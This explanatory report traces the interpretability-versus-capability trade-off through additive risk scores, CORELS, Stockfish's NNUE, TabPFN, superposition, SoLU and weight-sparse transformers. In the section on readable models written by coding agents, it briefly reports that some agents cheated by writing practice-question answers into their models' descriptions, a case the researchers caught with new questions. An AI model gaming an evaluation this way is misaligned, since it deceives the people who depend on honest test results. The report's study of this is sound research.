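score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here b is a baseline, x₁ is the first fact, such as age, and f₁ is its curve. The model then converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A curve can have any shape, so the risk might stay flat until age 60 and then climb steeply. But the points for age don't depend on any other fact, so a reader can plot and check each curve separately.

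The table shows a score for an imaginary pneumonia patient, with invented numbers.

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −3.0 |
| Age 72 | +0.9 |
| Heart rate 125 | +0.6 |
| Asthma | −0.5 |
| Total | −2.0 |

A score of −2.0 gives a 12% risk of death. Without asthma, the same patient would score −1.5, a risk of 18%.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict their risk of death. The model adds up a curve for each fact about a patient, plus terms for some pairs of facts, which people can view as heat maps. It learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals knew this and treated these patients so aggressively that they survived more often than others. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit first, so this rule could have put asthma patients at the back of the queue.

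The rule accurately described the records. Tests on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed it, because those patients had received the same care. A black box trained on the same data could have learned the rule without anyone noticing. The researchers found it because asthma had its own term in the model, which they could then correct. They still needed medical knowledge to see that the rule was a mistake.

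### Credit and criminal records

In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that required entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reports that black boxes were no more accurate than interpretable models on FICO's data. Her own team entered an additive model instead of a black box and won the contest's Recognition Prize. She is therefore describing a contest she took part in, but the prize suggests that the organisers also took her team's model seriously.

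She gives an even simpler example from criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole, and it takes more than 130 facts about each person. A program called CORELS produced a model that needs only age, sex and the number of earlier offences. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these rules applies:

1. The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
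2. The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
3. The person has more than three prior offences.

This model and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests on data from Broward County, Florida. But COMPAS is a weak comparison for learned models, because experts designed it from surveys without machine learning, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if its owner published it. Her stronger evidence is that standard machine learning methods don't predict new arrests much better than interpretable ones.

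Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff enter each fact wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 facts will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three.

CORELS finds its rules by minimising

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ sets the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list of rules could take longer than the age of the universe, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute. The interpretability cost here was a harder search, not lower accuracy, and the search was still cheap.

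### Many equally accurate models

Rudin suggests why interpretable models do so well. She uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Limited data can't determine a single correct model, so this set may contain many models that make different predictions. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains a simple model.

She suspects this because very different methods often perform about equally well on the same dataset. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, performance differed by at most 1% between methods. Being able to read the models helped her team more, because it let them find and correct mistakes in the data.

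A large set of accurate models may still contain none that people can read. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues trained image, language and medical models several times from different random starting parameters. The versions of each model scored almost the same on the usual test but sometimes very differently on tests of other properties, such as how they treated different groups of people. All of the versions were ordinary neural networks, and none was easier to read than the others.

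Rudin's main claim is about structured data with meaningful features, that is, tables whose columns measure something relevant, such as income or the number of late payments. Photographs are different because a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. For images, she proposes networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training examples, such as a bird's head with a typical sparrow's head. She says these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are built from. However, one of them identified about 80% of the birds in a standard test in 2018, when the best model identified 89%.

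### Stockfish's two evaluations

Stockfish is a free chess program developed by volunteers. Its search explores possible moves and replies, and its evaluation scores each resulting position. The search then chooses the move that leads to the best position it can force, skipping lines of play that couldn't change the choice.

Until 2020, Stockfish used an evaluation that experts had written by hand. It awarded points for chess concepts, and developers tuned the points by running many test games. The Chessprogramming wiki lists king safety among the concepts, along with tapered evaluation, in which a concept's value changes as pieces leave the board. For example, if a well-protected king is worth 0.6 of a pawn in the middle of the game and nothing at the end, it would add 0.3 halfway between the two. The evaluation has many more terms than a typical risk score, but each term has a stated meaning.

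On 6 August 2020 Stockfish's developers added an "efficiently updatable neural network" (NNUE), which takes only basic inputs such as where the pieces are. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network was trained on evaluations of millions of positions from moderate-depth searches. In effect, it learned to estimate immediately what a program had found by looking several moves ahead. A typical move changes few of the inputs, so the program recalculates only part of the network and can run it quickly on an ordinary processor.

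The developers used the same search with each evaluation and played the two versions against each other. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, which convert into an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in rating. In 60,000 games, the network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is a score of 63%, or a lead of 93 Elo points. A test with more processing power and longer games gave 89. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reports that the network version examined half as many positions per second. Because the games were timed, the 93-point lead already includes this disadvantage.

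Only these early tests isolate the effect of the evaluation. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200808-0635* (2020) records that a developer adjusted the search two days later because it no longer suited the new evaluation. In *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, Pohl (2025) tested a 2023 version with each evaluation and found the network 295 points stronger. Another chess programmer objected that the search improvements since 2020 might not help the handwritten evaluation. The developers had also stopped improving that evaluation but kept improving the network. The 295 points therefore reflect several years of work on the whole program as well as the switch to the network, which was worth about 90 points at the start.

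Stockfish's developers removed the handwritten evaluation from the development version on 11 July 2023, according to Soszynski's *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*. Stockfish's documentation, as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, gives August 2023. The first official release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024.

By then, the program used the old code only for positions where one side had a nearly decisive material advantage and speed mattered more than accuracy. Removing it lost roughly 2 Elo points, according to the developers' note in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. The developers had kept the code, about a quarter of the program, partly because they hoped it would suggest new inputs for the network. It never did, though they thought it was probably the best evaluation of its kind.

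The network didn't need large-scale compute to replace the handwritten evaluation. The original 90-point gain came from training on millions of positions. A participant in *Stockfish 16 released* says the 2023 network file is 38 megabytes, and the program still runs on ordinary processors. More recent networks do depend on computation done elsewhere. The developers of Stockfish 18 could train on more than 100 billion positions with evaluation data from Leela Chess Zero, another neural-network program. As with AlphaGo, people can still read the lines of play that the search considers, but they can no longer see how many points each concept contributes to the evaluation.

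### Why the outcomes differed

People do much of the work of predicting risk when they choose what to record in a risk table. The number of prior offences, for example, is useful on its own, so a model can give it points and add them to the points for other facts. In chess, by contrast, the value of a piece depends on where many other pieces are. A handwritten formula can include only the combinations that people have thought of and can put into words.

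Small improvements are also easier to measure in chess than in risk scoring. If a model that predicts arrests is right about 70% of 1,000 people, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a black box that is one point better would be hard to tell apart from it. Chance also limits how well any model can predict an arrest or a default. The rules of chess leave nothing to chance, and developers can generate as many games as they like. In one test, they removed the handwritten evaluation, played 100,000 games and detected a drop in score from 50% to 49.7%. Rudin's argument relies on limited data, and with this much data far fewer models would count as equally good.

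Predicting text resembles chess in both respects, even though text is partly random. A word's meaning depends on many other words, and developers can use trillions of tokens to detect small differences. The success of risk scores is therefore weak evidence that a simple readable model could replace a language model.

Priorities also matter, because a lender or judge may have to justify a decision, while chess developers mainly want to win games. But that need doesn't guarantee that people use readable models. Rudin points out that a company can charge for a secret score but would struggle to make money from three public rules, even if they were just as accurate.

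### TabPFN and readable models written by AI agents

Neural networks have also recently improved at making predictions from tables. One of the best known is TabPFN, a transformer pretrained largely on artificial tables. It takes the rows of a new table as context and predicts the missing answers without further training, much as a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

*AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN with 15 established methods on 65 datasets. TabPFN predicted best, well ahead of the most readable methods. However, the comparison used at most 1,000 rows from each dataset and tested only predictions of quantities, whereas most risk scores predict whether an event will happen. The paper also reported average ranks, which don't show how large the differences in accuracy were, so a lender that switched to TabPFN might gain very little accuracy,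 or enough to justify the loss of readability.

The main purpose of their study was to see whether AI agents could invent models that were both accurate and readable. They told a coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, to repeat these steps:

1. The agent edits a short program that defines a type of model.
2. An evaluation program trains the model on the 65 datasets and measures its accuracy.
3. The program also trains it on simple artificial data, prints a description of the result, and asks a language model questions about it, such as what the model predicts for a given input.
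4. The agent records both results and tries another idea.

Nine runs produced 467 working models. The table shows some of them. A rank of 0 would mean the best predictions on every dataset, and readability is the share of 157 new questions that GPT-4o answered correctly from the description.

| Model | Accuracy rank | Readability | Hidden model affects predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.16 | 17% | the whole network is opaque |
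| HingeEBM, by an agent | 0.19 | 71% | yes |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, by an agent | 0.36 | 80% | yes |
| HingeGAM, by an agent | 0.49 | 78% | no |
| SmartAdditive, by an agent | 0.62 | 73% | no |
| Linear regression and a small decision tree | 0.60 to 0.82 | 66% to 69% | no |

HingeEBM appears to be almost as accurate as TabPFN and far more readable, but the simple equation it prints leaves out a second model that corrects the equation's errors. Of the ten models that Singh and colleagues highlight, four of the five most accurate have a similar hidden part. These models probably did well on the questions because the artificial data were so simple that the hidden part had little to correct. On real data, the hidden part may account for much of the prediction.

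One of the study's examples shows how misleading this can be. The correct formula is

y = 2x₀ + 0.5x₁ + f(x₂)

where f(x₂) is 1.5x₂ when x₂ is positive and 0.3x₂ otherwise. If x₀ and x₁ are 0 and x₂ is −2, the right answer is −0.6. HingeEBM's printed equation uses a single slope for x₂ and gives −3.19. The printed version of SmartAdditive has a table of values for x₂ and gives −0.38, which is much closer. Both descriptions also begin with the heading "Ridge Regression", the name of a simpler method that neither model uses. This is the problem with labels that Wentworth described.

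Some agents cheated by writing answers to the practice questions into their models' descriptions. Singh and colleagues caught this by using new questions for the final test, where these models did much worse.

The agents made some progress even if we exclude the models that have hidden parts. HingeGAM is more accurate than the two simple methods in the table and easier for a language model to read, although it is much less accurate than TabPFN. Rudin acknowledges that building an interpretable model takes skilled work, and one of her collaborators spent months trying to construct a medical score by hand. Agents could reduce that work. All the agents' runs together processed about 70 million new tokens, and repeating the Claude Code runs would take three months of a $100 subscription.

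An opaque system that needs a lot of compute can therefore write a readable model that needs little and runs without the original system. As with distillation, the small model's compute doesn't include the compute used to train the large one. But unlike a distilled network, which is still opaque, a finished additive model can be inspected without trusting the agent that wrote it, provided the description covers the whole model. The agents can find a good readable model only if one exists for the task, so this approach is most promising for tasks like risk scoring.

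It is also unclear how well people would understand these models, because Singh and colleagues designed them for AI agents and tested them only on language models. When four data-analysis agents were given the new models, GPT-4o rated the quality of their analyses 8% to 73% higher.

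## Softmax linear units and superposition: why networks pack features together

ARC's researchers could explain only five of the 16 neurons in their 432-parameter network. In a transformer, neurons are the individual values inside the feed-forward steps. A large language model has millions of them, and most don't have one clear meaning either. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

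The main proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Overlap causes errors, but when features rarely occur together, these errors increase the loss less than leaving some features out would. If so, training for low loss favours networks that are hard to interpret, and a network that gave every feature its own neuron would be less capable than an ordinary network of the same size.

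### Two rare features in one dimension

Suppose a network has to store two features as a single number, h, and then recover both. Each feature is independently present with probability p, and equals 1 when present and 0 when absent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this case, a simple version of one in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022).

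The network could store the first feature and always output 0 for the second. It would be wrong whenever the second feature was present, so its average squared error would be p. Alternatively, it could store the first feature minus the second as h, and recover the two features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). ReLU replaces negative values with zero, as in the AlgZoo networks.

| Features present | h | Recovered features | Squared error |
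|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The second method fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability p², so its average error is 2p². If p is 0.01, that is 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for storing one feature. The overlapping method has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and its advantage grows as the features get rarer. Many features of language are very rare. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know about people who probably come up less than once in a million tokens. At one in a million, the overlapping method's error is 500,000 times smaller than the error from storing one feature.

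The method depends on the ReLU. A linear decoder, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant, can explain at most half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are. A researcher using a linear probe could therefore conclude that the network stores the features badly, even though a ReLU recovers them almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues explain the difference with a formula that balances the benefit of storing features against the interference between them. For a network without a ReLU, in which all features matter equally, the loss is roughly

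Σ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the vector that stores feature i, and wᵢ · wⱼ measures how much two vectors overlap. The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference, counting each pair in both directions. In one dimension, storing only the first of two features, with values 1 and 0, gives a loss of 1 + 0 = 1. Storing both, as 1 and −1, gives 0 + 2 = 2, so overlap makes the loss worse. With a ReLU, negative interference adds no loss when only one feature is present, so the loss for storing both falls from 2 to 0.

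### What trained networks do

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The switch from one arrangement to another was abrupt.

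These arrangements can fail when several features occur together. Three vectors in a plane can point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, so that every pair has a negative overlap and a ReLU removes the interference when only one feature is active. But if all three features are active and equally strong, their vectors cancel out, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

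Larger networks have much more room for features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Each neuron then contributes to many features, and each feature involves many neurons. To interpret the network, a researcher has to find the directions that represent features without knowing in advance what they are or how many there are.

Networks can also compute with overlapping features. Computing the absolute value of one number takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Elhage and colleagues trained networks with only 40 neurons to do this for 100 numbers of differing importance. When the numbers were usually nonzero, each neuron responded to one number and the network ignored the least important ones. Every neuron responded to several numbers when each number was nonzero only 0.1% of the time.

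It is less clear how often ordinary training leads to this. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which a network with 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 functions at once. Later researchers found that its advantage came from an unintended extra term in the task and disappeared when they removed the term. Another team trained a network on the corrected task, and it handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When they changed the loss to penalise large errors more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons. The amount of packing therefore depends partly on the loss function, which developers choose.

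### Overlap and the scaling laws

Superposition may also explain why loss falls so predictably as language models grow. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how loss depends on width, the number of dimensions in the vector that a transformer keeps for each token. Their argument for a network of width m is as follows:

1. The network stores far more than m features, as vectors of length 1 that point in fairly evenly spread directions.
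2. The squared components of any such vector along m perpendicular directions add up to 1, so they average 1/m. This is also the average squared overlap between two features.
3. When one feature is present, its overlap with another feature appears as an error in the recovered value of the other. The loss counts squared errors, so it is proportional to 1/m.

Doubling the width therefore halves this part of the loss. At a width of 1,600, the average squared overlap is 1/1,600, so a typical overlap is about 0.025.

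Without superposition, a network of width m would store only the m most common features, and its loss would depend on the total frequency of the features it dropped. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.2, the loss falls in proportion to m^(−0.2), so doubling the width reduces it by only 13%.

Liu and colleagues tested this in toy networks by controlling the amount of superposition. In some, they shrank the feature vectors slightly at every training step, which drove the less useful ones to zero. In others, they pushed the lengths of all the vectors towards 1. At the same width, networks with more superposition had a lower loss. With strong superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, though it fell faster than this when the frequencies were very uneven.

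They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured how much the tokens' vectors overlap in the table that turns a model's final vectors into token scores. The average squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell in proportion to m^(−0.91), with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent.

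The corrected Chinchilla constants give a similar result. In that formula, the part of the loss due to limited parameters falls as N^(−0.35), where N is the number of parameters. Wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues found that N grows in proportion to m^2.52 in the Chinchilla models, where m is the width. This part of the loss therefore falls as about m^(−0.88), since 2.52 × 0.35 ≈ 0.88.

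This agreement with theory is impressive for such a simple argument, but it doesn't establish the cause. Liu and colleagues couldn't vary the amount of superposition in the language models as they had in the toy networks. Depth also increased with width, so they had to assume that the loss from too few layers falls at a similar rate. Tokens are a crude substitute for features, and as Shi and colleagues point out, overlaps in the final table don't show what limits the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues also cite a different toy model that predicts the same loss proportional to 1/m by treating neurons as noisy copies whose errors average out, though they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

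If Liu and colleagues are right, superposition, which makes networks hard to read, also helps them improve as they get larger. A network without superposition would then have a lower scaling exponent, so the performance lost to interpretability would grow with size. They recommend encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones, but someone training for readable neurons would want to discourage it.

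### An activation function for readable neurons

Anthropic's researchers had tried to discourage superposition a few months before the toy-model paper. A feed-forward step passes its values through an activation function, such as ReLU. Most modern transformers use a smoother version that, like ReLU, acts on each neuron separately. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a function that makes neurons compete, called SoLU:

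SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + …)

The neuron with the highest value has the largest fraction, and all the fractions add up to 1. The table shows the effect on four neurons.

| Values before | Values after SoLU |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |

The vectors in the first two rows both start with length 4. The one that uses a single neuron keeps 95% of its length, but the one spread over four neurons keeps only 25%. This difference pushes training toward putting each feature on one neuron.

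With this change alone, neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. For a fixed amount of training text, this is like losing 30% to 50% of the training compute. The loss was greater for larger models, as Liu and colleagues' account would predict.

Elhage and colleagues then removed almost all of the performance penalty by adding a normalisation step after SoLU, which rescales the values to a standard spread. Across models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the SoLU versions performed as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size. They were slightly better at arithmetic and slightly worse at trivia questions, and SoLU slowed training by less than 1%.

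Elhage and colleagues measured interpretability by comparing 60 neurons from an ordinary model with 60 from a SoLU model at each of five model sizes. Three of the researchers looked at passages that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. One neuron, for example, responded to numbers only when they counted people.

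In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary versions and about 60% in the SoLU versions. In the largest model, which had 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons tested from each model, that difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas, which people can't recognise in two minutes. The extra normalisation step also helped by itself, as a 16-layer model with that step but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models.

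### Features hidden by normalisation

The normalisation step may have restored performance by letting superposition back in. SoLU shrinks a feature that the network has spread over many neurons, but normalisation then enlarges it again if no stronger feature is present. Dividing every value by the same number makes no difference to the normalised result, so the bottom of the fraction in SoLU cancels out:

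normalise(SoLU(x)) = normalise(x × e^x)

Later layers therefore receive the same values as they would from a function that acts on each neuron separately. Multiplying by e^x still favours large values, which may be why many features end up on single neurons. But much of the suppression visible in SoLU's output has no effect on the rest of the network.

Elhage and colleagues looked for hidden features in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Before normalisation, the neuron's weak activations mostly came from examples that fitted, but after normalisation many more came from unrelated text. This was an informal check of one neuron by someone who knew which examples were which, although the team had the same impression from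 looking at other neurons.

The loss and recovery of performance is only indirect evidence for superposition. Elhage and colleagues first added normalisation because they thought it would improve training, and better training may account for some of the recovery. But they think many of the features a SoLU model needs are probably harder to find than they would be in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at SoLU's output could miss those features and believe they had understood the whole model.

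HingeEBM, which paired a readable equation with a hidden second model, had a similar problem. In both cases, pressure to make one part readable may have moved some of the computation to a part that the readability test didn't examine. The share of readable neurons is therefore a poor measure of how interpretable a model is. Researchers also need to know how well the model would perform using only the parts they can read.

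Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their test for another reason. It used each neuron's strongest activations, but further experiments suggested that a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active. This is especially likely when developers choose a design that makes the strong activations readable. By 2023, Anthropic's researchers were extracting features after training instead of changing the model's design. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to do this for a one-layer transformer.

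### Opacity without superposition

Superposition can't fully explain polysemantic neurons, because neurons can be polysemantic even when features don't overlap. Suppose a network stores two features in two neurons, one in each. Rotating the two feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. Superposition didn't cause this mixing, so a network could avoid it without more neurons.

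Features can also share a neuron by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), as described by Shi and colleagues, studied networks that had enough neurons for every feature. Random starting parameters sometimes put several features on the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours few active neurons then kept them there. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites the same work as evidence that polysemantic neurons can form without a shortage of dimensions. A different training procedure might remove this kind of opacity without making the network less capable.

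Some features may not be single directions. The modular addition network, for example, needs both a cosine and a sine to represent a number, and neither means much by itself. Shi and colleagues report that researchers have found similar curved and multi-dimensional structures in language models, though nobody knows how common they are. Separating every overlapping direction would leave these structures in pieces that a reader would still have to put together.

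Finding a feature also doesn't show that the network uses it. Suitable random networks contain enough information for a linear formula to tell whether any two input features are both present, although nobody trained them to compute this. Only an experiment like the one with the Golden Gate Bridge feature can show that a network uses a feature.

Even a network with one clear meaning per neuron would be hard to understand as a whole. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues point out that GPT-3 has millions of neurons, and paying people to label them all wouldn't explain how they work together. This fits Byrnes's argument about size. Superposition makes the problem worse. It depends on both the world, which has many rare features, and the training method, which puts them into a network with too few dimensions to keep them separate.

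### Saving neurons or saving compute

Removing superposition is easy in a toy network. Elhage and colleagues did it by adding a penalty on hidden activations to the loss, and the network then stopped representing its less important features. They expect that doing the same in a language model of fixed size would greatly reduce performance.

However, superposition saves neurons, while developers mainly pay for FLOP. In an ordinary transformer, more neurons require more FLOP, because every neuron needs arithmetic for every token. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues imagine a network that spends arithmetic only on active neurons. If two features each occur in 1% of inputs, a shared neuron is active about 2% of the time. Two separate neurons would each be active 1% of the time, so they would need about the same total arithmetic, and the features wouldn't interfere with each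 other. Such a network would have far more neurons than an ordinary one, but it could be readable without needing more compute.

Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 skip some computation, but they can only skip whole experts, each with many neurons. A program also can't tell which individual neurons will be inactive without doing some arithmetic first. Elhage and colleagues think the ideal case is probably too optimistic, but they offer it as a reason to think that a competitive model without superposition might be possible.

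## Weight-sparse transformers: interpretable circuits at 100 to 1,000 times the compute

Elhage and colleagues tried to make neurons readable by having them compete. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead removed most of the connections between neurons. They trained small transformers on Python code while keeping most of the parameters at zero, so that each neuron could interact with only a few others. A feature spread over many neurons needs many connections, so this restriction discourages superposition.

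The experiment also helps separate the two explanations of opacity, because it compares restricted networks with ordinary ones of equal capability. The restricted networks used much smaller circuits, some simple enough to draw on a whiteboard, but took 100 to 1,000 times as much compute.

### Training with most connections at zero

A network's weights are the parameters that connect one part of it to another. In each training step, the program adjusts every weight as usual, then keeps only the largest in each table of weights, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it kept one weight in four, the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 would become 0.9, 0, 0 and 0. A weight set to zero can return if a later adjustment makes it one of the largest.

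In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Most of the experiments used models with 8 layers and vectors 2,048 numbers wide. The rule 12 × layers × width² gives such a model about 400 million weights, so about 400,000 would be nonzero at that sparsity.

Training works better if the model doesn't start out this sparse. The program begins with all the weights and steadily lowers the number it keeps over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. It also leaves each neuron at least four connections, so the neuron is less likely to stop responding altogether.

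Gao and colleagues left one table dense, meaning that most of its entries aren't zero. It records how likely each token is to follow the one before it. The table is easy to understand, and the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs because the table already does. Two much larger OpenAI models wrote the training text, which consisted of 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple Python code and 25 billion of more varied Python code.

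### Finding the circuit for one task

Even a very sparse model does many things at once, so the researchers looked for the part that handles each task separately. They wrote 20 tasks, and in most of them the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. In one, it chooses between the word "in" and a colon in a loop. In another, it must keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string.

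They divided the model into nodes. A node might be a neuron, one number in an attention unit's vectors, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel, which is a single number in a token's vector. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find a small circuit, they used a method called pruning:

1. The program freezes the model's weights and gives each node a score between −1 and 1. It keeps nodes with positive scores and replaces the value of every other node with that node's average over the training text.
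2. It runs the model on examples of the task and calculates the loss on the task plus λ × the number of nodes kept.
3. It adjusts the scores by gradient descent to lower this total. An on-off switch gives no useful slope to follow, so the program treats it as a smooth curve when it works backwards.
4. It then searches for the smallest number of nodes that still reaches a target loss.

As in CORELS, λ sets the penalty for a more complicated explanation. A removed node can still supply a constant, but it can't carry information about the particular input. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings for each model and task. They also ran the reverse test, removing the circuit from the full model, and the model's performance on the task collapsed.

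### How the model closes a quotation

A Python string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for double marks. The sparse model's circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains how it works:

1. The opening mark's vector records a single mark in one channel and a double mark in another.
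2. In the first layer, one neuron combines these channels to detect a mark of either kind. A second neuron has opposite signs for the two kinds.
3. In a later layer, an attention unit uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second neuron's output to copy its type to the current token. It ignores the tokens in between.
4. The copied type raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

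This is roughly how a programmer would solve the problem. The circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete these few edges.

One of the channels also has the same meaning outside the task. Across the whole training text, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this example because it was unusually clear.

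### Counting brackets

Another task tests whether the model can tell a flat list, which ends with one closing bracket, from a nested list, which needs two. The circuit for this task detects opening brackets, then uses attention to average the result over all the tokens so far. A later layer classifies the list as nested if the average is high.

A programmer would keep a count instead, and Gao and colleagues realised that an average would sometimes fail. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, while a flat list with one has an average of 0.1. If the nested list continues for another 30 tokens with no new opening brackets, its average falls to 0.05, which is lower than the flat list's.

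When the researchers tried long nested lists on the full model, it did wrongly predict a single bracket. They could also make it predict two brackets for a flat list by adding a misleading code comment before it. The long-list trick also worked on dense models of similar ability, so the circuit had led the researchers to a weakness in models they hadn't analyzed.

This circuit is less tidy than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers' description leaves out another 59 components, which have 1,217 more edges. They could only partly explain how the model tracks a variable's type. In their explanation, one attention step copies the variable's name to the place where its type appears, and a later step uses the name to look up the type.

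### Smaller circuits and the capability frontier

Across the 20 tasks, the sparse models' circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same pretraining loss. Matching the loss matters because a weaker model might have smaller circuits simply by doing less.

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. The researchers could improve this trade-off by making the whole model larger. With more neurons and the same number of nonzero weights, a model can predict text better and still have simple circuits. This fits Elhage and colleagues' account, in which networks pack features together because they have too few neurons.

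A much more capable model would probably need more nonzero weights too. Gao and colleagues couldn't keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as an unsolved problem. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

The researchers also acknowledge that people don't necessarily understand a circuit just because it is small. Some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things, especially in the harder tasks. Some nodes carry information in how strongly they respond, so a label such as "inside a list" doesn't fully explain them. All 20 tasks are simple, and a complex behaviour in a more capable model might have an enormous circuit or no simple description at all.

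### What the extra compute pays for

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times the training and inference compute of a dense model of comparable capability, which is a compute-equivalent gain of between 1/100 and 1/1,000. If the ratio held at larger scales, a sparse model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 would match a dense model trained with 5 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the range from Chinchilla to DeepSeek-V3. Nobody has measured whether the ratio holds, and it would grow with scale if sparse models had a lower scaling exponent than dense ones.

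Most of this arithmetic is unnecessary. When 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, 999 of every 1,000 multiplications by a weight give zero, but the chip still performs them. These multiplications account for about all of the extra compute. An interpretable model may therefore need little more useful arithmetic than an ordinary one, although a program still has to identify which weights to keep.

Skipping the zeros is difficult because AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and the nonzero weights are scattered irregularly. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in these units but only about 60 trillion in its general-purpose ones, which can handle scattered weights. In theory, skipping zeros on the slower units saves time only if fewer than about 1 weight in 16 is nonzero. In practice, the researchers found that the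 threshold was about 1 in 100.

Skipping multiplications by zero would speed up inference more than training. By the 6ND rule, training takes three multiplications of about equal size: one to run the model and two to work backwards from its error. Only two of them use the weight table, which is mostly zeros. The third calculates the adjustment for every weight from two dense tables, so even if the other two took no time, training would be at most three times as fast. The researchers think a program might be able to skip most of the third multiplication too, by estimating which weights will be kept or checking only occasionally.

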